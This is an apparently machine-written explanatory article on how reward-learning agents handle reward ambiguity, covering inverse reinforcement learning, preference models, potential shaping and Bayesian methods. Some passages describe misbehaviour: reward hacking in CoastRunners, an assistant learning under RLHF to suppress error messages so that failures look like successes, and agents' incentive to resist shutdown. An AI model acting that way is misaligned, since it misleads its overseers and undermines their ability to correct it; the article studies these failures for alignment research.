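# How reward-learning agents can handle reward ambiguity, and the evidence for each design

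## What is reward ambiguity, and what would resolve it?

Reward ambiguity arises in machine learning when a system tries to infer what people want, and several answers fit the evidence equally well but would lead to different behaviour in some situations. A household robot may have watched its owner tidy the kitchen a hundred times and still be unable to tell whether the papers on the desk are rubbish or a manuscript. It still has to decide what to do with them. Researchers have proposed several designs for handling such cases, and they claim more for some than for others.

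### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high score. An agent acts step by step in an environment: it takes an action, and the environment moves from one state to the next. A policy is the agent's complete rule of behaviour, giving the probability of each action in every state. A reward function R scores each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total, called the return. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a step from state s to state s′ by action a earns R(s, a, s′), and the return is

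G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Someone has to supply R, and many tasks don't come with one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that a game has a score, but answering emails or running a business does not, so the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Hand-written substitutes can fail badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a reward without doing what the reward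 was meant to measure.

Instead of writing R by hand, a designer can use reward learning, in which the system infers R from human data. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the data are demonstrations, and the task is to find the reward function that the demonstrator was maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that it is ambiguous, because any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. One of these is always the function that gives zero reward to everything, since it makes every behaviour equally good.

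The set of all reward functions R that fit the evidence is now called the feasible set. For a demonstrator who behaves optimally, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it as every R under which the demonstrator's expected return is the highest any policy could achieve. The feasible set can also be defined for other kinds of evidence. If a person likes one sequence of actions at least as much as another, it contains every R that gives the first at least as high a return as the second. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) combines several pieces of evidence by intersecting their feasible sets, so new evidence can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

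### Learning from comparisons

Many tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the clip they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices while the agent trained on the network's current predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

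Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance and a three-point lead gives it 95%, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. A video clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

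Developers of language models adopted the same method. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response, then fit that number to human comparisons. The result is a reward model, and training a policy against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2026 the leading developers used many rounds and several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but they still used reward models fitted to comparisons.

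The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw output as an absolute measure of quality. The formula also relies on assumptions about people that real raters often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and judgements of different pairs are independent of one another and of who is judging.

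With only a feasible set, an agent can separate possible rewards from impossible ones, but it can't treat one possible reward as more likely than another. A posterior gives each candidate reward a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward R after seeing the data is proportional to the probability of the data if R were the true reward, multiplied by the probability of R before seeing the data.

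### A robot with two candidate rewards

Suppose the household robot has narrowed its owner's wishes down to two candidate reward functions, R1, which treats loose paper as clutter, and R2, which treats it as work in progress. The owner compares a clip of the robot throwing out an old newspaper with a clip of it filing the newspaper away. R1 scores the first clip 2.2 points higher than the second, and R2 scores it 2.2 points lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner therefore has a 90% chance of choosing the first clip if R1 is correct and a 10% chance if R2 is correct. The owner chooses the first clip. If the robot initially considered R1 and R2 equally likely, its posterior is now 0.9 for R1 and 0.1 for R2.

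Then it reaches the desk.

| Action | Worth under R1 (probability 0.9) | Worth under R2 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold: shred the papers | +10 | −20 |
| Safe: put them in a box | +4 | +4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

A robot that adopts R1 outright shreds the papers, because 10 is more than 4. If R2 was right, the owner is 24 points worse off than if the robot had put the papers in the box. Whether shredding could still be a reasonable gamble depends on the decision rule, but the robot's mistake is to discard R2 before deciding. It would then shred just as readily if the odds favored R1 by only 51 to 49, or if a mistake lost the owner 2,000 points instead of 20. It has no reason to ask the owner, since no answer could change its plan, and it counts being switched off only as a loss of 10 points.

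Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning methods, including the most popular ones for learning from demonstrations and from comparisons, pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were the true one, without estimating how bad the outcome could be if that choice is wrong.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

The robot may be unable to choose between R1 and R2 because it has too little data, because its data could never separate the two, or because it misreads the owner.

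Reward ambiguity is mildest when it comes from too little data. A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise the probability of R1 from 0.9 to 0.988, and a third would raise it to 0.999. Uncertainty that shrinks this way is called epistemic, because it comes from a shortage of evidence rather than from noise in each answer. When people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it to enough of them recovers the true scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result through a long line of statistical work. Leike and colleagues were similarly confident that unlimited data from the right situations would be enough, but they worried about how much people can feasibly label and how a reward model behaves in states the agent has never visited.

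Now suppose that the owner only compares clips from the kitchen, where there is no paper. R1 and R2 predict the same choices there, so the posterior stays at exactly 0.9 however many comparisons the owner makes. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that produce the same expert behaviour, and that the same holds for comparisons when two rewards produce the same preferences.

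Some reward ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference is only one of units, like dollars and cents. Ambiguity is harmful when rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator but to different behaviour in another. Demonstrations in new environments help resolve this, such as a driver on new terrain or a mouse in a new maze. Adding demonstrators can help too, though Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, find that useless candidates, such as a reward that scores everything alike, remain in the feasible set (the rewards consistent with the demonstrations)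 even as it shrinks.

A wrong model of the human is harder to notice. Every reward-learning method needs a behavioural model, such as Bradley-Terry, which is an assumption about how a person's wishes turn into actions or choices. IRL methods commonly assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat errors in this model as a separate problem from ambiguity in the data. They argue that nobody will ever eliminate these errors outside very narrow domains, because doing so would take a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would settle many of the main questions of psychology. For instance, people discount the future in ways that most IRL models leave out, and many are averse to risk.

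The robot's owner may have picked the clip of the newspaper going out because it ended with an emptier table, without thinking about paper. After ten such choices, the robot's odds in favour of R1 rise from even to about 3.5 billion to one, but it has still learned nothing about the manuscript. More data of this sort makes the problem worse, so a confident posterior is no evidence that the ambiguity has been resolved.

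Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An owner who shreds a manuscript may want it gone and act competently, or want it kept and do exactly the wrong thing, and both pairs yield the same behaviour. With no restriction on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. They argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not help, because the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one. Inferring the reward therefore requires an assumption about how rational people are, which cannot come from observation alone.

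Researchers dispute how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies conditions, which Hong and colleagues consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. The results are compatible because both allow small errors to have large effects in the worst case. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether real people's mistakes satisfy Hong and colleagues' conditions, which experiments would have to test.

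### Three standards

Whether the ambiguity is resolved depends on what the agent is required to do. Three standards apply to every design below.

The most demanding standard is identification, which requires the design to find the right reward. Amin and Singh count a method as successful if the reward it returns would lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true one in every environment, so the reward's units do not matter. An agent that meets this standard can use what it has learned in a new house or a new job. It may still act badly, because training can fail to produce a policy that maximises the reward well, which Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap.

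Another goal is acceptable action, which means choosing something tolerable under every candidate reward without finding out which is right. Boxing the papers qualifies because it is worth 4 under both R1 and R2. Skalse and colleagues give the strict version, in which ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the task at hand. Lazzati and Metelli replace this yes-or-no test with the largest loss that the agent's choice could incur under any reward in the feasible set. Both guarantees cover only the candidate rewards. If the owner actually wants nobody to touch the desk, boxing the papers may be a serious mistake that checking it against R1 and R2 would not reveal.

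Correctability is a weaker requirement. The agent may be wrong about the reward, and may even act on the wrong one, as long as people can stop it or change it. A robot that is certain of R1 does no harm if its owner can switch it off on its way to the shredder, which gives an outcome of 0 instead of −20. One obstacle, which Leike and colleagues list among their design problems, is that an agent typically has an incentive either to switch itself off or to keep others from doing so. Correctability also depends on people noticing the error in time, since switching the robot off can't restore papers it has already shredded.

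### The families of designs

Bayesian methods keep a posterior over the candidate rewards instead of settling on one. Uncertainty-aware reward models estimate how far off each of their scores might be. Cautious decision rules favour actions that would still be acceptable if the leading candidate is wrong. One such rule is pessimism, which lowers an option's score in proportion to how uncertain its reward is. Agents that ask people seek evidence that would distinguish the candidates, when the answer is worth the trouble of asking. Assistance games treat the human and the machine as two players with a shared payoff that only the human knows. Corrigible agents have no incentive to prevent or manipulate correction or shutdown by the people in charge, and some designs aim to achieve this without relying on the agent's uncertainty about its reward.

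## How far can data pin down a reward?

If the household robot could watch its owner forever and ask for unlimited comparisons, chance errors would average out, but many rewards would still fit the data. The simplest is the zero reward that Ng and Russell pointed out. Another gives one point for whatever the owner does in each situation and nothing for anything else. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes Ng and Russell's remedy, which was to pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is only a tie-breaking rule and adds no evidence about what the owner wants.

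### Potential shaping

Some of the remaining rewards look perfectly sensible. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of them in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now receives the (discounted) potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run, the additions are

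[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of zero; if it goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. This leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it starts, so every plan's return shifts by the same amount and the same plan remains best.

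An example with three states is enough to show this. The robot starts in the hall. It can go straight to its charging dock or do the dishes in the kitchen first. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the hall, 20 for the kitchen and 0 for the dock.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Kitchen to dock, dishes done | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
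| Hall straight to dock | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 |

Under the true reward, the kitchen route returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route returns 5. Under the shaped reward, they return 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 and 3. Both returns are lower by 2, the potential of the hall, so the robot does the dishes under either reward. But someone reading the shaped reward would conclude that the owner values visiting the kitchen and dislikes clean dishes.

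### When the leftover ambiguity matters

A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrow it down only to a class of candidates. Skalse and colleagues define when this ambiguity is harmless. Let f map a reward to the data a learner would see, and let g map it to whatever the designer wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The data cannot distinguish two rewards if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair, so whether it is harmless depends on what the designer wants from the reward.

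They then worked out the class for each common kind of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the human.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random mistakes, where worse mistakes are rarer | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
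| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments any stretching that preserves order and keeps zero at zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, which show only the order of the options. For example, someone who never errs makes the same choices among three outcomes whether they are worth 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. The difference matters when choosing whether to gamble. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, worth 5 on average, is better than the middle outcome in the first case but worse in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are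 close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. This advantage depends on people erring exactly as the model assumes. The fragment result also needs unusually flexible comparisons, including comparisons between a single step and no step at all.

If the designer only wants an optimal policy for the environment that supplied the data, nearly every source in the catalogue is good enough. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because of gambles like the one above.

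### Moving to a new environment

The guarantee can fail when the robot is moved to a new house. Many learned rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. In the training house, setting off for the kitchen always got the robot there, so a reward of 16 for setting off fits the data. In the new house, the kitchen door is locked. The robot tries the door, stays in the hall, collects 16 points and tries again. Repeating this forever is worth 16 / (1 − 0.9) = 160 points, compared with 3 for docking, so the robot never stops. Under the true reward, trying the door earns nothing and the robot should dock.

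If the learned reward had depended on whether the robot arrived, the shaping formula would have given each failed attempt 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 points, and the robot would have given up. Full potential shaping preserves the best behaviour under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor γ stays the same. If γ falls to 0.4, docking at once earns more than going to the kitchen under the true reward (5 points against 4), but the kitchen still earns more under the shaped reward (12 against 3).

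Letting the reward depend on an action's outcome creates a different problem, because rewards that fit the training data equally well can disagree once the environment changes. Suppose a cupboard door sticks half the time. A reward of 4 whether it opens or not has the same average as 12 for opening and −4 for sticking, so the owner's behaviour can't separate them. If somebody oils the hinge so that the door always opens, pulling it is worth 4 under the first reward and 12 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences differ between the training and new environments, for any values a designer picks, some reward fits the training data perfectly and produces those values. The theorem covers every data source that can't distinguish rewards with the same average over outcomes, including demonstrations of optimal and noisily optimal behaviour. This is a worst-case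 result, so a learner with good built-in assumptions may still transfer well, though the data don't guarantee it.

### What more environments buy

One remedy is to let the robot watch its owner face a locked door. It would see the owner give up, and could then discard the 16-point reward.

Amin and Singh studied a learner that can put the demonstrator in any environment. The number of environments it needs to identify a reward over d states to within an error ε grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a roughly constant number of environments. For learners with a limited choice of environments, they give a procedure that repeatedly picks the available environment expected to shrink the set of possible rewards the most.

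Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough, if the demonstrator's behaviour carries more information. They assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, of weight λ, for keeping its choices varied. Such a demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better they are. For a single demonstrator with policy π, every reward that fits has the form

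R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The function v gives the total the demonstrator expects to collect from each state onwards, bonus included. The data say nothing about v, so any choice will do. This is potential shaping again, with −v as the potential. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and 100 remain free.

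A second demonstrator with the same reward R but a different discount rate or different dynamics gives a second equation for R. Setting the two expressions for R equal at every state and action gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the two sets of v. If the environments differ enough, these equations fix the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair value-distinguishing, meaning that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behavior the same in both environments.

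Their condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They stack the two environments' transition probabilities and discount rates into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also recovered the reward in a 100-state grid, both from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates and from two who differed only in their discount rates.

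No number of demonstrators can identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what they do, which is common in real environments. For example, an owner who cannot adjust the building's heating reveals nothing about the temperature they like. This missing information becomes a problem if the robot is later given control of the thermostat.

Rolland and colleagues therefore require only that every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment where the agent will work. This can also be checked with a rank calculation, which tests whether a demonstrator in the new environment would add any information about the reward. In a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushed the agent about, four demonstrators, each under a different pattern of wind, were enough for the learner to behave optimally under a new pattern, although the reward it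 recovered was visibly wrong. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552 and identification needed 799, yet the data were enough to predict behaviour in a market with much larger shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered it exactly.

A single demonstrator working to a deadline can sometimes provide the variety alone. People choose differently with an hour left than with a minute left, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which those changes identify the reward up to a constant. The learner must know the final state's value, and the demonstrator's possible actions must lead to sufficiently different mixes of states.

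All these theorems assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. Real estimates contain errors, and Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The theorems also assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator plans. Suppose the impatient owner, with a γ of 0.4, steers the robot straight to the dock because the delay reduces the value of clean dishes from 10 points to 4. A robot that assumes a γ of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that clean dishes are worth less than 5.6 points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested a learner that had to infer the discount rates as well as the reward. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount rates had a matching reward that explained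 the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. In the paper's main test problems, only the true discount rates could reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour.

A discount rate is a single number. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the learner knows nothing about how a person's planning works, and here watching the person in more environments need not help. Their argument for why simplicity does not help either starts from three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour whatever:

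- The person wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, mistakes included, and picks the most rewarding action every time.
- The person hates everything they do, and picks the worst action every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines to that program. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and a learner that is built to favour simplicity will favour them.

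A sensible explanation needs more information, because it must separate preferences from biases and specify how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that some of this information is not in the behaviour, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. Their whole argument also depends on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite reward remains a problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the explanation.

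The modest assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative. They point out that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. Their result is a serious objection to learning values from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one if the learner starts with a few good assumptions.

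Research on misspecification examines how accurate the assumptions have to be. Skalse and Abate review two ways to improve them. Researchers can build in known biases or train a system to learn the human model from data. Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 were more encouraging. Wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved, which is consistent with the worst cases in the theory being rare.

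Comparisons raise the same problem. The standard model assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. If a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the dock, a clip of two steps towards the dock and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2. The model therefore predicts an even split, though most people would surely prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. This model predicted real people's choices better than the standard one, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

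### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person may judge well and still be wrong about the facts. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. They model a rater who sees an observation, forms beliefs about what might have produced it, and scores it by the average return under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the score as a judgement of what really happened, so with unlimited comparisons it trains the policy that looks best to the rater.

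In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, which prints an error message if it fails, or run it with a command that suppresses errors. A log with no message might mean that the assistant never tried or that it failed and hid the error. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, a silent log scores better than one with an error message, and the assistant learns to hide its failures. They call this deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better to the rater than an optimal one does and the rater overestimates it more. A rater can also be too suspicious. If successful installations are normally silent and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants. They call this overjustification, which means that the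 policy gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't optimal must show at least one of these faults, compared with an optimal policy that looks worse.

The obvious repair is to tell the learner what the rater believes. Write B for the table of the rater's beliefs, so that B·G lists the average return the rater expects after each observation. Even with B known exactly and unlimited comparisons, the learner can't distinguish the true return G from

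G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0

and c is a constant. Here G′ is any change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the rater considers the two equally likely. Returns of 6 and 6 then fit the same feedback as returns of −8 for the normal installation and 20 for the one with errors suppressed. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors even though it understands the rater perfectly. Potential shaping is different, because it changes only how the reward is spread over a run. Here the data leave open which outcome people prefer.

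Lang and colleagues tested the repair with simulated raters in four small cases. Standard RLHF failed in all four. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because, under their theory, the data left that case ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

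No one could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. Each feature has a fixed value to the rater, and an outcome's worth is the sum of its features' values, weighted by how strongly each is present. The rater's score is the same sum, but calculated from the features the rater believes are present.

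If the learner knows those beliefs, it can solve for the values like a set of simultaneous equations. In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Features | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral lesson 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear plot 1, moral lesson 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness 1, moral lesson 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear plot 3, moral lesson 2 | 4 |

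The only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for a moral lesson. Four scores are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story, if nothing else matters to her.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features the rater believes are present in the examples. Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. For example, if the learner knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it doesn't need the third story.

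A reviewer doesn't have to be right about every example for a learner to identify the reward. Suppose someone reviews four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The reviewer believes none of the four has a hole, so the learner can't tell from the scores how bad holes are, and even a reward that favours them fits the scores. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that the reviewer notices fixes this, even if they still miss the first one. The learner can then work out how bad the reviewer considers a hole and apply that value wherever a hole really exists.

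To do so, the learner has to recognise holes that the reviewer overlooks and know what the reviewer believed. Lang and Forré suggest that a large pre-trained AI model could represent what really happened, while a second version of it represents what the reviewer would think had happened. The second version could be the same model instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy from its training. They call matching the reviewer's beliefs the most speculative part of the plan, and did not test it. Even if it works, reviewers must recognise each kind of harm at least some of the time. If they never notice one kind, and the learner has no other information about it, their feedback is compatible with a reward for causing it.

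## What does an agent gain by keeping probabilities over rewards?

When several rewards fit the data, an agent can keep them all and assign each a probability. Its decisions can then reflect how likely each reward is and how much is at stake if that reward is correct. But under the most obvious decision rule, the probabilities change the agent's behaviour less than one might expect.

### How Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning works

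*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method of inferring a posterior over all possible rewards instead of searching for one.

The designer first chooses a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before the agent sees any demonstrations. A designer who knows nothing about the task can treat every reward within some range as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter, a bell curve centred on zero is a better choice.

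The likelihood says how probable the demonstrations are under each reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator chooses a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to any number of options, with returns as the scores. The number α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At zero, the choices are random and reveal nothing.

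Suppose the owner steers the robot from the hall, either to the kitchen to do the dishes or straight to the dock. The robot is considering two possible rewards. The first values clean dishes highly, giving the kitchen route a return of 9 and the direct route 5. The second values them less, giving the kitchen route 3 and the direct route 5. With α at 0.5, the owner picks the kitchen 88% of the time if the first reward is right and 27% of the time if the second is. If the robot initially considers the two rewards equally likely, seeing one kitchen trip raises its probability for the first reward to 0.77, and seeing three raises it to 0.97.

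The choice of α matters a great deal. If the designer sets it to 2, one trip straight to the dock multiplies the odds against the reward that favors dishes by about 2,900, so an owner who pressed the wrong button would badly mislead the robot.

In real problems, the reward for every state is unknown, so there are too many candidate reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with a random reward function, changes it slightly, and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old versions. If the new version is more probable, the program moves to it. If the new version is a third as probable, the program moves to it with a chance of one in three. After many repetitions, the program has visited each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only the ratio of two probabilities,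 so the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one cancels out.

Each comparison requires the optimal behaviour for the new reward, which takes a lot of computation to find. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm reduces this work by keeping the current optimal policy and revising it only when another action becomes better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that random steps also waste computation, because the sampler rejects most large steps and small ones produce near-duplicates. Its method uses the slope of the posterior to find distant rewards that are still plausible.

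Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sampling during training. Their neural network estimates a mean and a spread for every Q*, and the reward then follows by subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best Q* in the next state).

In tests on 100 random grid worlds, with 25 demonstrated steps in each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. Those of AVRIL, a fast method from 2021, contained it only 52% of the time, so AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident. QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. In the Atari game Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that keeps no posterior. However, the grid-world demonstrators chose actions exactly as the likelihood assumes, so the test doesn't show how accurate the intervals would be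 with human demonstrators.

### What the data leave to the prior

Dividing Bayes' rule for one reward by Bayes' rule for another gives

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = [P(data | R₁) / P(data | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both rewards make the data equally probable, the first bracket equals 1, and the odds stay where the prior put them.

Demonstrations can't distinguish a reward from a potential-shaped version of it, because shaping lowers Q* equally for every action in a state and the change cancels in the likelihood. In the earlier shaping example, a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 10 on each step's reward would favour the true reward over the shaped one by 3.3 to 1, because the true reward's numbers happen to be smaller. More demonstrations would not change those odds.

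Methods that return a single reward can also have a built-in prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the learner knows the demonstrator's full optimal policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under one particular prior, which favours rewards close to zero.

### Why a fixed posterior acts like one averaged reward

Suppose the agent will learn nothing more about the reward and wants the highest expected return. For any policy π, let d(s, a, s′) be the number of times it is expected to take each step, with later steps discounted. Its return under a reward R is

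V(π, R) = Σ d(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′).

The values of d depend on the policy and the environment but not on R. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

Σ P(R) V(π, R) = Σ d(s, a, s′) × [Σ P(R) R(s, a, s′)] = V(π, R̄),

where the outer sum on the left runs over rewards and R̄ is the posterior average of all of them. Every policy has the same expected return under the whole posterior as under the single reward R̄, so the same policy is best for both. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007.

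For the robot at the desk, shredding is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on average, boxing is worth 4 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot shreds the papers. A robot that was certain the rewards were 7, 4 and 0 would do the same.

Averaging over the posterior is still better than adopting R1 outright, because it accounts for both the odds and the stakes. The robot shreds only if the probability of R1 is above 0.8. It would use the box if the odds were 51 to 49 in favor of R1, or even 90 to 10 if a mistake would lose the owner 2,000 points.

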